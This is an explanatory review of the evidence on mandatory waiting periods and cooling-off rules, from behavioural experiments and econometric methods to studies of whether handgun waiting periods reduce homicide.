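# Mandatory waiting periods and cooling-off rules: what the evidence shows

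## What is a mandatory waiting period, and how is its effect measured?

A mandatory waiting period is a legally required interval between asking for something and getting it. For example, a buyer who pays for a handgun on Monday may have to wait until Friday to collect it. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025), an experimental study of rule-making, lists waiting periods for gun purchases, abortion, sterilisation, marriage, divorce and adoption. These rules all separate the choice from the act, which leaves time to back out.

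Two related rules often go by the same name. A cooling-off right lets a person cancel an agreement within a fixed time without giving reasons. In the United States, buyers generally have three days to cancel a purchase from a door-to-door seller. A review period is a waiting period during which a third party, such as an agency, examines the proposed act and may stop it. Companies planning a large merger, for example, notify the competition authority and wait to close the deal while officials study it. A handgun waiting period is also a review period if the police use the days for a background check.

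People call all of these "cooling-off periods", but they differ in the default at expiry, meaning what happens if nobody acts before the period ends. A gun buyer who forgets to collect the gun doesn't get it, while a customer who forgets to cancel a purchase keeps the vacuum cleaner and the debt. In merger control, the deal can usually go ahead if the agency doesn't act.

### Four ways a delay can work

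If fewer people acquire handguns after a state adopts a four-day waiting period, several different things could have happened during those four days.

Rage and despair are transient states, in which a person briefly wants something they would not want later. A buyer who was furious on Monday may be calm by Thursday. A delay that outlasts the state prevents the act because the person no longer wants to do it. This is cooling off in the strict sense, and it requires only the passage of time.

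A waiting period can also give people time to get information or advice. A gun buyer's sister hears about the purchase and objects, a patient reads up on an operation, or a customer finds the same encyclopedia at half the price. These people may have been calm throughout and only learned more during the wait, in which case an adviser at the start might have worked as well.

A waiting period can also give a third party time to check whether the buyer is eligible. If a clerk finds a conviction that bars the buyer from owning a gun, for example, the sale stops even if the buyer still wants the gun. For this purpose, the wait only has to last as long as the check.

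Finally, a waiting period deters people by making them return. The buyer has to come back on Friday, which may mean a second day off work and a second bus fare, and some people will not bother or cannot manage it. Who gives up depends on money, distance and free time, so the rule stops people who made up their minds months ago as well as people acting on a whim. If one law prevented 100 divorces because tempers settled, and another prevented 100 because couples could not afford a second trip to court, the divorce statistics would look the same.

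Under a cooling-off right the trouble falls on the other side. Cancelling takes the effort, and inertia keeps the contract alive.

### Hot and cold states

People who shop for groceries when hungry tend to buy too much, because they choose as if they would be that hungry all week. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) uses this example to illustrate projection bias, the tendency to assume that future wishes will resemble present ones. The paper argues that people generally know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate how much.

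In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, which Loewenstein and colleagues describe, office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Among those due to receive it right after lunch, 26% picked an unhealthy snack if they chose while full, compared with 42% if they chose while hungry. Among those due to receive it late in the afternoon, when they could expect to be hungry, the figures were 56% and 78%. The workers' choices reasonably reflected how hungry they could expect to be the following week, but were also affected by their current hunger, which had no bearing on the following week.

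Loewenstein and colleagues write the bias as a weighted average. Let u(c, s) be the satisfaction a person gets from c in state s. Someone who is now in state s′ predicts:

predicted u(c, s) = (1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′)

The number α ranges from 0, where the prediction is correct, to 1, where the person assumes today's feelings are permanent.

The formula predicts mistakes in both directions, since people undervalue a tent when their mood is flat and overvalue it when they are in high spirits. The argument for delay is that someone who wrongly fails to buy can buy tomorrow, but someone who wrongly buys may be stuck. Suppose a tent costs $100 and will give ten days of use, worth $8 a day on average. A clear-headed shopper doesn't buy it, because the use is worth only $80. On a sunny Saturday, though, camping feels worth $14 a day. A shopper with an α of one half then expects $11 a day,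 or $110 in all, and buys. A single sunny day is enough to cause this mistake, while gloomy days do no lasting harm. By this reasoning, people who get many chances to do something hard to undo will do it too often.

Loewenstein and colleagues apply the same reasoning to marriage and divorce, and to suicide, which is irreversible. They cite a study in which researchers scored the will to live of 168 cancer patients in end-of-life care on a 100-point scale. The scores fluctuated by an average of 30% within 12 hours and by more than 60% within 30 days.

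Psychologists call states such as rage, craving and sexual arousal "hot" and calm ones "cold", and people in either state misjudge what they would want in the other. Heroin users at a clinic valued an extra dose of a substitute drug, due five days later, almost twice as highly when they chose just before that day's dose as when they chose just after it. In the other direction, only 10% of healthy people in one survey said they would accept gruelling chemotherapy for three more months of life, compared with 42% of cancer patients. The calm choice may therefore not be the true one. A wait helps only if the later wish deserves more weight and the wait outlasts the state, as four days would for most quarrels but perhaps not for a depression.

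Michel and Stenzel (2019), in *Model-based Evaluation of Cooling-Off Policies*, modelled a market where buyers have projection bias. They found that even there, a compulsory wait can leave buyers worse off. A right to return goods does not always help them either, and neither policy is always better than the other.

### How the official reasons changed

Lawmakers did not start from this psychology. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) traces the American consumer rules to Britain, where the Molony committee proposed a right to cancel hire-purchase agreements (buying in instalments) in 1962. The committee wanted buyers to have a full chance to understand the bargain and weigh it against their needs and means, but it called the idea that one party could cancel a finished bargain "novel and not inherently attractive". Parliament legislated in 1964 and Michigan followed in 1965.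 In 1968 Congress gave borrowers a right to cancel many loans secured on their homes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, held hearings on door-to-door selling in 1971 and then issued its three-day rule.

Witnesses at those hearings talked mostly about sellers. Salesmen posed as survey-takers or offered free gifts to get through the door. Customers could have walked out of a shop, but at home they felt that they could not throw out a guest. They also had no way to compare prices. Witnesses mentioned impulse buying as one complaint among several.

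By 2000, Rekaiti and Van den Bergh were explaining cooling-off rights in different terms: irrational behaviour, situational monopoly power and asymmetric information. Sovern considers this the old case restated in the language of economics. Atwell (2015), in *Cooling off periods in franchise contracts*, argues that the reasons themselves changed over the twentieth century, as government advisers dropped the traditional consumer-protection reasons and took up a paternalism that draws on behavioural science. On Atwell's account, disclosure documents and compulsory advice had meanwhile dealt better with the original problem, and the cooling-off right survived because new advocates took it up.

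Both readings are partly right. Nearly every later argument had already been made in 1971. Senator Frank Moss told the FTC that high-pressure selling would become pointless if buyers had time to reconsider, and Loewenstein and colleagues made much the same argument about sellers' incentives three decades later. But the emphasis did shift from dishonest sellers to buyers' own fallible judgement, which changes what would count as success. A rule against hard selling can work without any cancellations if it makes sellers behave better, while a rule against impulsive decisions has to get people to change their minds.

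Evidence played a small part in either period. The FTC relied on complaint counts and on state officials' reports that complaints had dropped sharply after their states adopted such laws. Sovern calls the record on these points murky.

### Comparing changes with changes

A drop in complaints, gun sales or divorces after a new law is weak evidence by itself that the law caused it, since they might have been falling everywhere. Researchers usually address this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change where a law was adopted with the change over the same period where it was not. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call it arguably the most popular design for research in which experiments are impossible. The invented figures below are handgun sales per 10,000 adults.

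| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that adopts a waiting period | 100 | 84 | −16 |
| State that does not | 80 | 74 | −6 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −10 |

Sales fell by 16 in the adopting state and by 6 in the neighboring state, which had no new law, so the law's estimated effect is a drop of 10. The two states can start from different sales levels, but the estimate assumes that sales in both would have changed by the same amount without the law. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) call this assumption parallel trends in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*. Researchers can't observe what would have happened in the adopting state without the law, so they check whether sales in the two states moved together in earlier years. Roth and colleagues warn that these checks often lack the statistical power to detect a real divergence, so passing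 one is only weak evidence that the assumption holds.

The method also assumes that the law has no effect before it starts. This assumption fails if there is anticipation, meaning that people act early to avoid an announced wait. If 5 buyers per 10,000 bring their purchase forward to beat the deadline, the adopting state's figures become 105 before the law and 79 after, a change of −26. The estimate doubles to −20, although the law has prevented no additional purchases. This happens because each early buyer adds a sale before the law and removes one after it.

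### When places adopt at different times

States usually adopt a given law in different years. For decades researchers handled this with a two-way fixed effects regression, which accounts for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes from year to year. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2025), in *Introduction to DiD with Multiple Time Periods*, describe it as by far the leading approach in applied work. The regression combines many two-state comparisons, some of them bad. Roth and colleagues call a comparison "clean" if the other state has not yet adopted the law and "forbidden" if it adopted the law earlier.

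A forbidden comparison can make a law that lowers sales appear to raise them. Suppose a waiting period cuts sales by 4 in its first year and by 12 from its second year on, and nothing else affects sales. State A adopts it in year one and State B in year two. Between those years, sales fall by 4 in State B and by another 8 in State A, where the effect is still growing. Using State A as the control gives an estimate for State B of −4 − (−8) = +4, although the true effect is −4. Newer methods avoid this error by comparing adopters only with places that have never adopted the law or have not yet adopted it.

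Two recent papers tested how much this problem affects published findings. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to rerun 1,430 analyses from 116 economics papers with the older simple regression and two newer methods. The estimate changed sign in 12.0% to 14.9% of comparisons, depending on the newer method. Much of that was noise. The sign changed and the two estimates also differed by more than chance would readily explain in only 2.8% to 3.9% of comparisons. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, ran the same test on 355 analyses from business journals and found sign changes in 18.0% to 25.1% of comparisons. Both found that one of the newer methods disagreed with the simple regression less often where more places had never adopted the policy. Most American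 states have no handgun wait, which is somewhat reassuring for studies of those waits. Older studies that used the simple regression are therefore worth rechecking, but these results don't justify dismissing them automatically.

### Building an imitation state

Sometimes no single state makes a fair comparison. The synthetic control method instead compares the treated state with a weighted average of untreated states, with weights chosen so that the average closely matches the treated state's outcomes before the law changed. The weights might be 50% for one state, 30% for another and 20% for a third. The gap between the treated state and this average after the law changes is the estimate of the law's effect.

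Wisconsin is a case where the synthetic control method can fail. The state repealed its 48-hour handgun waiting period in June 2015, and *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* (Powell, 2026) examines how the repeal affected suicide. Eight states had waiting periods throughout and could serve as comparisons. But Wisconsin's handgun suicide rate was already rising relative to theirs before the repeal, which undermines a plain difference-in-differences. In 73 of the 161 months before the repeal, Wisconsin's rate was also higher than that of any of the eight states, so no weighted average of their rates could match it in those months.

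Powell gets around this by imitating every state with a mix of other states, which can include Wisconsin. Suppose that Wisconsin makes up a quarter of the mix for some other state. If the repeal raises Wisconsin's rate by 4, the mix rises by 1 while the rate in the state it imitates doesn't change. Dividing that gap of 1 by a quarter gives the original 4. Powell's method also includes a different test for whether a result is due to chance, because the usual test works poorly with so few states. Researchers usually pretend that each comparison state changed its law and check whether the real case stands out. With nine states in all, even the most extreme result has a one-in-nine chance of arising by accident, which is too high to meet the usual standards of proof.

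### What can still go wrong

No study design removes substitution, which means reaching the same end by another method, place or legal route. A buyer who faces a wait at the gun shop may find a private seller or drive across the state line. Purchases across the state line can also distort the estimate. If 3 of the 10 missing buyers in the table above go to the comparison state, and the two states are the same size, sales there end at 77 instead of 74. The estimate grows to −13, although only 7 sales have disappeared.

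Legislatures also often pass several laws at once. If a state introduces a waiting period and a stricter background check on the same day, difference-in-differences and synthetic control both measure the combined effect. Only places that adopted one without the other can help separate the two effects.

These hazards, together with the different ways a delay can work, suggest three questions to put to any study of a wait.

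Researchers can measure a waiting period's effect by checking whether fewer people finish the process, such as by collecting a gun, obtaining a divorce decree, or keeping a contract past the last day for cancelling. A four-day wait delays every sale by four days even if it prevents none, so a study has to run long enough to count purchases and other acts that were only postponed.

The number of initiations, meaning people who start the process by filing, applying or ordering, helps show whether a waiting period gives people time to reconsider or deters them through inconvenience. People who will change their minds don't know it yet, so they should start as often as before and drop out during the wait. If fewer people start at all, the trouble of waiting has probably put them off. A change in South Korean divorce procedure later allowed researchers to test this. The measure is imperfect, because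 the inconvenience of a second trip can also make people drop out after they start. The distinction matters because whether a wait is worthwhile depends partly on how many firmly decided people it burdens for each rash act it prevents.

Measuring the effect also requires checking whether the same harm appeared elsewhere. A fall in handgun suicides means much less if suicides by other methods rise to match, so the total number of suicides is the figure to look for.

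## Do people choose differently in experiments when made to wait?

In an experiment, researchers can randomly assign who has to wait. The two groups are then alike on average, so any difference in their choices comes from either the wait or chance. Participants also can't avoid the wait by buying before a deadline or driving to the next state. But the stakes are small: a few euros, an hour or two of dull work, a bag of flour.

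### Anger over ten euros

Much of this research uses the ultimatum game, in which two strangers have 10 euros to share. One, the proposer, suggests a split, such as 8 euros for herself and 2 for the other player, the responder. If the responder accepts, both collect their shares, but if he refuses, both get nothing. According to *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability*, responders nearly always accept fair splits but often give up money by rejecting offers below 40% of the total, and they reject far less often when they believe they are playing a computer. Anger at the other player is a plausible reason, but a considered dislike of unfairness would also lead them to refuse.

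If the reason is anger, a delay should help. Grimm and Mengel (2010) tested this in *Let me sleep on it* with 168 students in Maastricht. After seeing their offer, one group of responders answered immediately and then filled in a questionnaire. The other group filled in the questionnaire first, which delayed their answer by about ten minutes. Without the delay, nobody accepted an offer of 1 euro and 16% accepted 2 euros. With it, 66% accepted 1 euro and 75% accepted 2 euros. The delay did not significantly change acceptance of higher offers.

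Each group had only 42 responders, and only some of them received such low offers, so the percentages are imprecise. But Grimm and Mengel report similar figures in the journal version, where fewer than 20% accepted low offers without a delay and 60–80% accepted them with one.

The responders spent those ten minutes answering questions about their favourite colour, logic puzzles or social justice, so they had little opportunity to weigh the offer. The choice of questionnaire made no difference. The result looks more like anger fading than careful thought, and this experiment comes closer than the others to showing cooling off in the strict sense.

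It is less clear whether the calmer answer was the better one, since responders earned only slightly more with the delay and the difference was not significant. The delay changed the proposers' incentives much more. Given how responders behaved, a proposer did best by offering 5 euros if the answer came at once and 1 euro if it came after ten minutes. Proposers knew about the delay in advance and offered somewhat less when there was one. A wait that calms people down can therefore also benefit the person who made them angry.

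Other experiments contradict the result. In *Fast to Forgive, Slow to Retaliate*, longer delays led people to reject more of the mildly unfair offers, while they rejected severely unfair ones regardless of the delay. Andersen and colleagues (2018), cited in *Waiting to Choose* (Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, 2022), found that time to reflect did not change how much people gave to a stranger or whether they cheated. So people do not consistently become more generous, more forgiving or more selfish after a pause.

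### A day to reconsider

Ten minutes is far shorter than any legal waiting period. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, tested a 24-hour delay in an online ultimatum game with 1,250 participants, most of them German students. Proposers could offer only an even split or an 8-to-2 split. Responders gave an answer, then learned that they could change it a day later. If they ignored the reminder email, their first answer stood. This resembles a cooling-off right more than a waiting period, because responders had already committed to an answer before the 24 hours began.

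Some participants received cash. Others received lottery tickets worth 1 euro each on average, with six prizes of 500 euros, to make the stakes feel high at low cost.

| Responders offered 2 out of 10 | Cash | Lottery tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of responders | 94 | 112 |
| Rejected at first | 43% | 28% |
| Rejected a day later | 39% | 21% |
| Switched from no to yes | 9 | 11 |
| Switched from yes to no | 6 | 3 |

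The evidence is weak for Oechssler and colleagues' conclusion that cooling off works when the stakes seem high. It rests on 11 people switching one way and 3 the other. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only changes in the expected direction. A two-sided test gives about 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The study also didn't randomly assign people to wait, since every responder answered both before and after a one-day delay. Without a comparison group that answered twice in quick succession, the study can't separate the effect of waiting from the effect of being asked again.

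Responders who had received the unfair offer still reported more anger when they made their final decision a day later than those offered the even split, and the cash and lottery groups were about equally angry. The chance of a prize led some lottery players to accept despite their anger. Nine of the 11 who switched to yes explained that two tickets were better than none.

A ten-minute wait before the first answer thus had a much larger effect than a day's wait after it. One explanation is that people dislike reversing themselves, which Oechssler and colleagues mention as a reason their figures may be too low. If so, a waiting period should prevent more rash decisions than a cooling-off right of the same length. But one game took place in a laboratory and the other online, and the samples and rules also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

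### Waiting to choose and waiting to receive

A wait can come after people learn their options but before they may choose, or between their choice and its result. Real rules often mix the two. For example, a handgun buyer who pays on Monday and collects the gun on Friday chose before the wait, but he can still change his mind during it.

Imas and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish between these. They paid 122 online workers $20 to count the zeros in tables of 150 digits, at about a minute a table. Each worker divided the tables between two consecutive one-hour work periods. Postponing usually meant doing more tables. Under one schedule, for example, a worker could do 40 tables in the first period, 60 in the second, or a mixture. Finishing early did not shorten the session, so doing the work first meant less work and more free time in total.

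| Group | Saw the options | Chose | Started work | Average tables put in the first period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | At the start | At the start | At once | 30.4 |
| Wait before choosing | At the start | An hour later | After choosing | 35.4 |
| Choose early, work later | At the start | At the start | An hour later | 31.6 |
| Idle hour first | After an hour | After an hour | After choosing | 29.1 |

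People who waited to choose put 17% more tables in the first period, and the share of choices that put every table there rose from 46% to 73%. Choosing an hour ahead had a much smaller effect, which could be due to chance. An idle hour before people saw the options had no effect, so the change came from having the options in mind during the wait.

This result is hard to reconcile with the usual economic account of impatience, in which a present-biased person multiplies the weight of everything that is not immediate by a number β, which is below 1. With a β of 0.9, unpleasant work that starts later feels 10% less bad than the same work now, so people put it off. Choosing an hour ahead should therefore help, because both work periods are then in the future, but waiting an hour should not, because the work is immediate again when the hour ends. Imas and colleagues instead found that waiting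 helped more than choosing ahead. They found some present bias, with an estimated β of 0.91, but the lack of time to think had a larger effect, equivalent to multiplying by 0.84.

Their preferred explanation is that people picture future outcomes only vaguely and give little weight to a vague picture. In the mathematical version, a person's first estimate of a future benefit is its true value multiplied by

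D = 1 / (1 + noise / spread)

Here "noise" is the variance of the error in the mental picture, and "spread" is the variance of the values the benefit might plausibly have. If the two are equal, D is one half, and a benefit worth 10 counts as 5 on average. Each further attempt to imagine the benefit brings the estimate closer to 10, and a wait gives people time for more attempts. The same account predicts no effect on schedules where people lose nothing by postponing. The effect on those schedules was smaller and not significant, but it was not clearly different from the effect on the other schedules, so this prediction is only partly tested.

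The online workers might have asked a friend for advice during the hour, so Imas and colleagues repeated the experiment with 72 people in a laboratory, without phones or conversation. They found an increase of 14%. To test whether waiting made people more reflective in general, they also gave participants three questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Those who had waited averaged 2.00 correct answers, against 1.97 for the others. People had thought about the particular choice but had not become more reflective in general.

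Delaying the payments can also change what people choose, even when they choose immediately. The Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, described online lotteries that Dai and Fishbach ran in the United States, China and Hong Kong. When people chose between $50 in three days and $55 in 23 days, 31% took the larger prize. When the dates were 30 and 50 days away, 56% did. Dai and Fishbach also found that people who learned of a choice a month before making it were more patient. But as Imas and colleagues point out, people can get new information and talk to others during a month, so the cause is harder to identify than after an hour's wait in a laboratory.

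People can also be told to think without being made to wait. Neither Grimm and Mengel nor Imas and colleagues gave such an instruction, and Imas and colleagues leave open whether it would strengthen a wait or work just as well without one. The question matters for policy because a prompt is much less burdensome than a second trip to a courthouse.

### Flour and vegetables

Two field experiments tested waiting periods on ordinary shoppers. In one, Imas and colleagues gave coupons for cassava flour, a staple food, to 258 customers of a small grocery in Bukavu, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. Some customers could use the coupon immediately for one bag, or get one more bag for each day they waited, up to five. For the others, the same schedule started the next day. Of the customers who could use the coupon immediately, 25% redeemed it for a single bag, compared with 9% of those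 who had to wait.

Part of this gap may have causes other than reflection. Customers who could use the coupon at once were already in the shop, while the others had to come back in any case. Some may also have doubted that the shop would honour the coupon later. The gap remained after adjustments for distance from the shop, trust and access to food, but Imas and colleagues accept that they cannot rule these explanations out.

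*Behavioral Food Subsidies* (Brownback, Imas and Kuhn, 2025) reports a larger trial with low-income shoppers in the United States. A phone app offered 30% off fruit and vegetables. Some shoppers learned of the discount in the shop, and others learned of it between 4 and 48 hours before the trip. Some could choose a discount on baked goods instead. The analysis covered 805 shoppers and 2,767 trips. The discount alone raised spending on fruit and vegetables by about $5.11 a trip, and the wait added $1.46, or 28% of the discount's effect.

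However, the wait made little difference to which discount people chose, with 76% picking fruit and vegetables without it and 79% with it. Among shoppers who had no choice of discount, the wait added $1.14, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). Brownback and colleagues also found that the wait raised the share of the food bill spent on fruit and vegetables by only half a percentage point, well within the range of chance. Only shoppers who chose their discount before the wait showed a clear increase in that share. Early notice may simply have helped people plan a bigger shop. The differences between the groups were also most noticeable on the first two of the four trips, which hints that a wait may have less effect when repeated.

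### What a few dollars can say about divorce or violence

*Paternalism and Deliberation* measured people's beliefs about waiting rather than its effects. In a survey experiment, Americans set limits for someone playing a gambling game. The player could open up to 25 boxes worth $20 each, but one hidden box wiped out all the winnings. The rule-makers expected players to take less risk after a day's wait, but they capped the number of boxes just as tightly as when the player chose at once. Those who could impose a wait themselves added it on top of the cap. Their caution is reasonable, given the mixed results above.

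The experiments show that a delay can change choices without a background check, a second journey or new facts. This effect is hard to isolate in studies of real laws, because a law usually inconveniences people as well as delaying them. However, the effect sizes from the experiments can't be applied to real laws. None of the experiments compared a three-day wait before choosing with a three-month one, so they offer no basis for preferring either. Responders in Oechssler's experiment were still annoyed over 2 euros the next day, and a threatened or humiliated spouse may stay angry much longer.

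Low stakes could bias the results in either direction. When more is at stake, people may think harder, as the lottery players perhaps did, or strong feelings may keep them from thinking carefully. Imas and colleagues also followed common practice and carried out only one of each worker's choices, picked at random. Reddinger (2025) asked workers to divide a workload between two weeks and found far stronger present bias when they knew their choice would be carried out. Standard experiments may therefore understate how impulsive people are in real decisions.

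Laboratory experiments also show only a modest average shift among students and shoppers. To prevent violence, a handgun waiting period has to stop the very few buyers who would otherwise shoot someone, and we can learn almost nothing about those buyers from an average.

In the counting experiment, people had only just learned of their options, so the wait gave them their first chance to think. Someone who files for divorce after two years of quarrels has already had that chance. The experiments therefore suggest that a compulsory wait would do little for most long-considered divorces and more for a petition filed the morning after a fight. It is also harder to tell whether a wait leads to better choices about divorce. Nearly everyone is better off with fewer tables and more flour, but even a clear fall in divorces would not show whether the couples who stayed married were better off.

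## Do handgun waiting periods reduce homicide?

American handgun laws have changed often enough for researchers to compare death rates before and after a waiting period took effect. The biggest change came in February 1994, when the federal Brady Act began requiring people who bought handguns from licensed dealers to wait five days while local police checked whether they could legally own one. The wait was meant to allow time for this check, but it also gave angry buyers time to calm down. The Act did not apply to private sales.

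Eighteen states and the District of Columbia already checked buyers' backgrounds, so the act exempted them. Several other states avoided the wait by setting up systems that checked buyers almost instantly. On 30 November 1998, a national system of this kind, run by the FBI, replaced the federal wait. Many states then dropped their own waits because the police no longer needed the time to check buyers.

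According to *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults*, six states and the District of Columbia had waiting periods for all firearms by January 2024, and four more states had them for certain types, such as handguns. These periods ranged from 3 to 14 days. Some states also require a permit, which takes time to get. New Mexico and Maine adopted waiting periods later that year.

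### A 17% fall in gun homicides

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, studied every change in state handgun waits from 1970 to 2014. They counted any compulsory delay as a wait, including the delay from a permit system that covers both dealer and private sales. By this definition, 43 states and the District of Columbia had a wait at some point. The study uses a two-way fixed effects regression, which in words is:

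log of a state's gun homicide rate in a year = the state's usual level + the nationwide change that year + effect of a wait + effect of a background check + effects of other conditions + an unexplained remainder

The other conditions are alcohol consumption, poverty, income, urbanisation, the Black share of the population and the age mix. Because the gun homicide rate is in logarithms, each estimate represents a proportional change in it. The estimate for a waiting period is −0.186, and e^−0.186 is 0.83, so a waiting period is associated with a 17% lower gun homicide rate.

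For an average state, this means about 36 fewer gun homicides a year. Luca and colleagues calculate that waiting periods prevented about 750 gun homicides a year in the 17 jurisdictions that had them in 2014, and that extending them to the rest of the country would prevent another 910. Homicides by other means did not change significantly, so there is no sign that killers switched to other methods.

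States choose when to adopt a waiting period and may do so when violence is already changing. Luca and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis covering only 1990 to 1998, when the Brady Act forced 19 states to introduce one. It also showed a 17% fall.

Details in the paper's supplement weaken the result. The main estimates weight states by population, so California counts for far more than Wyoming. When every state counts equally, the fall shrinks to 6% over the long period and about 1% over the Brady years, and either could be due to chance. Waits may have worked better in large states, as Luca and colleagues infer, or a few large states may have become safer for other reasons.

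The decline in gun homicides may also have begun before the waiting periods did. Gun homicides in adopting states were 4% below the expected level two years before adoption, 7% below it one year before, 10% below it in the year of adoption and 16% below it a year later. The gaps before adoption are not statistically significant, and Luca and colleagues conclude that the effect appears only once the law is in force. When the regression allows each state its own long-run trend, the estimated fall is 12%.

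### How recoding 16 states changed the answer

An earlier study, *Homicide and Suicide Rates Associated With Implementation of the Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act* (Ludwig and Cook, 2000), found no clear effect on homicide. It compared the 32 states that had to comply with the act and the 19 exempt jurisdictions, using the four years before the law and the four years after. It looked at victims aged 21 and over, because killers and victims tend to be close in age and dealers could not sell handguns to anyone younger. Adult gun homicide rates in the two groups had moved closely together before 1994, while juvenile rates had not.

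After the law, adult gun homicides fell by about 10% more in the 32 states than in the others, with an uncertainty range from a 28% fall to a 12% rise. That range includes both no effect and the other study's estimate of a 17% fall, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

Luca and colleagues argue that Ludwig and Cook misclassified many states, and they recoded 16 of them. Tennessee, for example, had a fifteen-day wait long before the Brady Act. Pennsylvania had a two-day wait, South Carolina had instant checks, and Idaho had the federal wait for only four months before it set up its own instant checks.

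Such errors shrink the estimated effect. Suppose that waiting periods cut gun homicides by 17%, but half the people in the "treated" group live in states where nothing changed. The group's rate will fall by only about 8.5%, which is much harder to distinguish from chance variation.

With only the state coding corrected, the simplest version of the Brady analysis by Luca and colleagues showed a 10% fall in gun homicides, which was not significant. The estimate reached 17% when they added a separate term for background checks. The recoding made it easier to separate the effect of waits from that of checks, because it identified more states that gained a check without gaining a wait. But the recoding also treats Pennsylvania's two-day wait as equivalent to the federal five-day one, which is reasonable only if the length of a wait makes little difference.

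*Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun* (Edwards, Nesson and colleagues, 2018) also studied waits and permit delays, using data from 1990 to 2013. It found fewer gun suicides but no statistically significant change in homicide, in either health records or crime reports. However, the study adjusted for accidental gun deaths as a rough measure of gun ownership. If waits prevent killings by reducing gun ownership, this adjustment could have hidden part of the effect.

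### A rush to buy handguns

President Obama's re-election in November 2012 and the mass shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School a month later led to record gun sales, because people feared tighter laws and felt a greater need to protect themselves. *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership, and Homicides* (Koenig and Schindler, 2023) compares, during this six-month rush, states that already had waiting periods or permit delays with states where a buyer could take a handgun home the same day. Since the delays were already in place, the study does not depend on when states chose to adopt them.

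Handgun sales rose everywhere, but less in the states with delays. The 2018 version of the paper put the difference at 14%, measured by background checks for handgun sales. Google searches about buying guns showed no similar difference, so people in the two groups of states seem to have been about equally interested in buying. Searches are only a rough measure of how many people set out to buy a gun, but the pattern suggests that the delays kept some people who wanted a gun from getting one. Even short delays were associated with lower sales, which Koenig and Schindler take as a sign that many of the lost sales were impulsive.

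During the same months, homicide rates in the states with delays were about 2% lower than expected from the earlier difference between the two groups. The 2018 version estimated 3% and attributed the entire change to gun killings, many of them during arguments. Most of the additional women killed in states without delays died at home.

If a waiting period stops someone from buying a handgun, it can prevent a killing months later that the buyer was not considering when they went to the shop. Someone who buys a pistol in a panic in January still has it during a quarrel in April.

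### Why 17% and 2% differ

Part of the gap exists because the 17% refers to gun homicides and the 2% to all homicides. In the main analysis by Luca and colleagues, the matching figure for all homicides is 12%.

The studies also measure different effects. Luca and colleagues estimate the total effect of a waiting period, while Koenig and Schindler estimate only its additional effect during a rush. If waits always kept homicides 5% lower and the rush widened that gap to 7%, Koenig and Schindler would find an effect of 2%. Both results could therefore be right, but only if waits prevent roughly a tenth of all homicides in ordinary times.

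A 17% drop in gun homicides is hard to believe if waits work only by letting tempers cool. At least one in six of the gun homicides that would happen without a wait would have to involve a handgun that the killer bought from a dealer a few days earlier. If the share were only one in six, every one of those buyers would have to give up the plan because of the wait. But Edwards and colleagues note that most criminals say they got their guns through theft, family, friends or private sales.

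*The Association Between the Purchase of a Handgun and Homicide or Suicide*, by Cummings and Koepsell, provides some indirect evidence on timing. It compared 117 homicide victims with similar people who had not been killed. Buying a handgun from a dealer was associated with about twice the risk of being killed, and the risk stayed higher for more than five years. The study looked at purchases by victims, not killers, so it cannot show how soon buyers kill, but it does show that the danger associated with a purchase lasts beyond the first week.

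A comparison with background checks also makes 17% look high. In 1996, officials in the 32 Brady states turned away about 44,000 buyers. Ludwig and Cook projected from Californian arrest records that these refusals would prevent about eight homicides. For the Brady period, Luca and colleagues estimate that waiting periods prevented 39 gun homicides a year in an average state, or about 740 across 19 such states. If so, making eligible people wait five days saved about 90 times as many lives as refusing guns to people with criminal records. The comparison is rough because far more people wait than are refused, but the difference is very large.

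Waits might instead work by reducing the number of guns in circulation, as they seem to have done in 2013. This could prevent many more killings, including some with guns that the first buyer would have resold. But guns last for decades, so selling fewer new ones should reduce killings only gradually, whereas the fall that Luca and colleagues estimate is nearly complete within a year of adoption. Neither explanation fits a 17% reduction, and a reduction of a few percent is much easier to explain.

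### How certain is any effect?

Chance may have inflated the larger estimate. Schell, Griffin and Morral (2018), in *Evaluating Methods to Estimate the Effect of State Laws on Firearm Deaths*, used simulations to show that studies of state gun laws usually have too little statistical power. When a real effect is small and the data are noisy, an estimate often reaches statistical significance only if it overstates the effect.

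Schell, Smart and colleagues (2024), in *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, used data up to 2019 to predict each state's death rate from its rates in the previous two years and the state's characteristics. They then checked whether death rates departed from that prediction in the five years after a law took effect. Their model covers ten gun laws at once, which helps separate the effect of waiting periods from the effects of laws that states often adopt alongside them.

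The best estimate was that waiting periods reduce gun homicides by 1%, with a 53% probability that they reduce them at all. The method starts by assuming, based on a survey of experts, that a single law is unlikely to change gun deaths by more than about 20%. This assumption pulls large estimates towards zero, but it does not explain why the probability is so close to 50%.

The table converts the published estimates into percentages.

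| Study | Years | Change in gun homicides | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ludwig and Cook, adult victims | 1990–1997 | −10% | −28% to +12% |
| Luca and colleagues, main estimate | 1977–2014 | −17% | −28% to −5% |
| Luca and colleagues, states weighted equally | 1977–2014 | −6% | −18% to +6% |
| Luca and colleagues, Brady period | 1990–1998 | −17% | −27% to −5% |
| Luca and colleagues, Brady period, states weighted equally | 1990–1998 | −1% | −11% to +9% |
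| Schell, Smart and colleagues | 1981–2019 | −1% | −13% to +14% |

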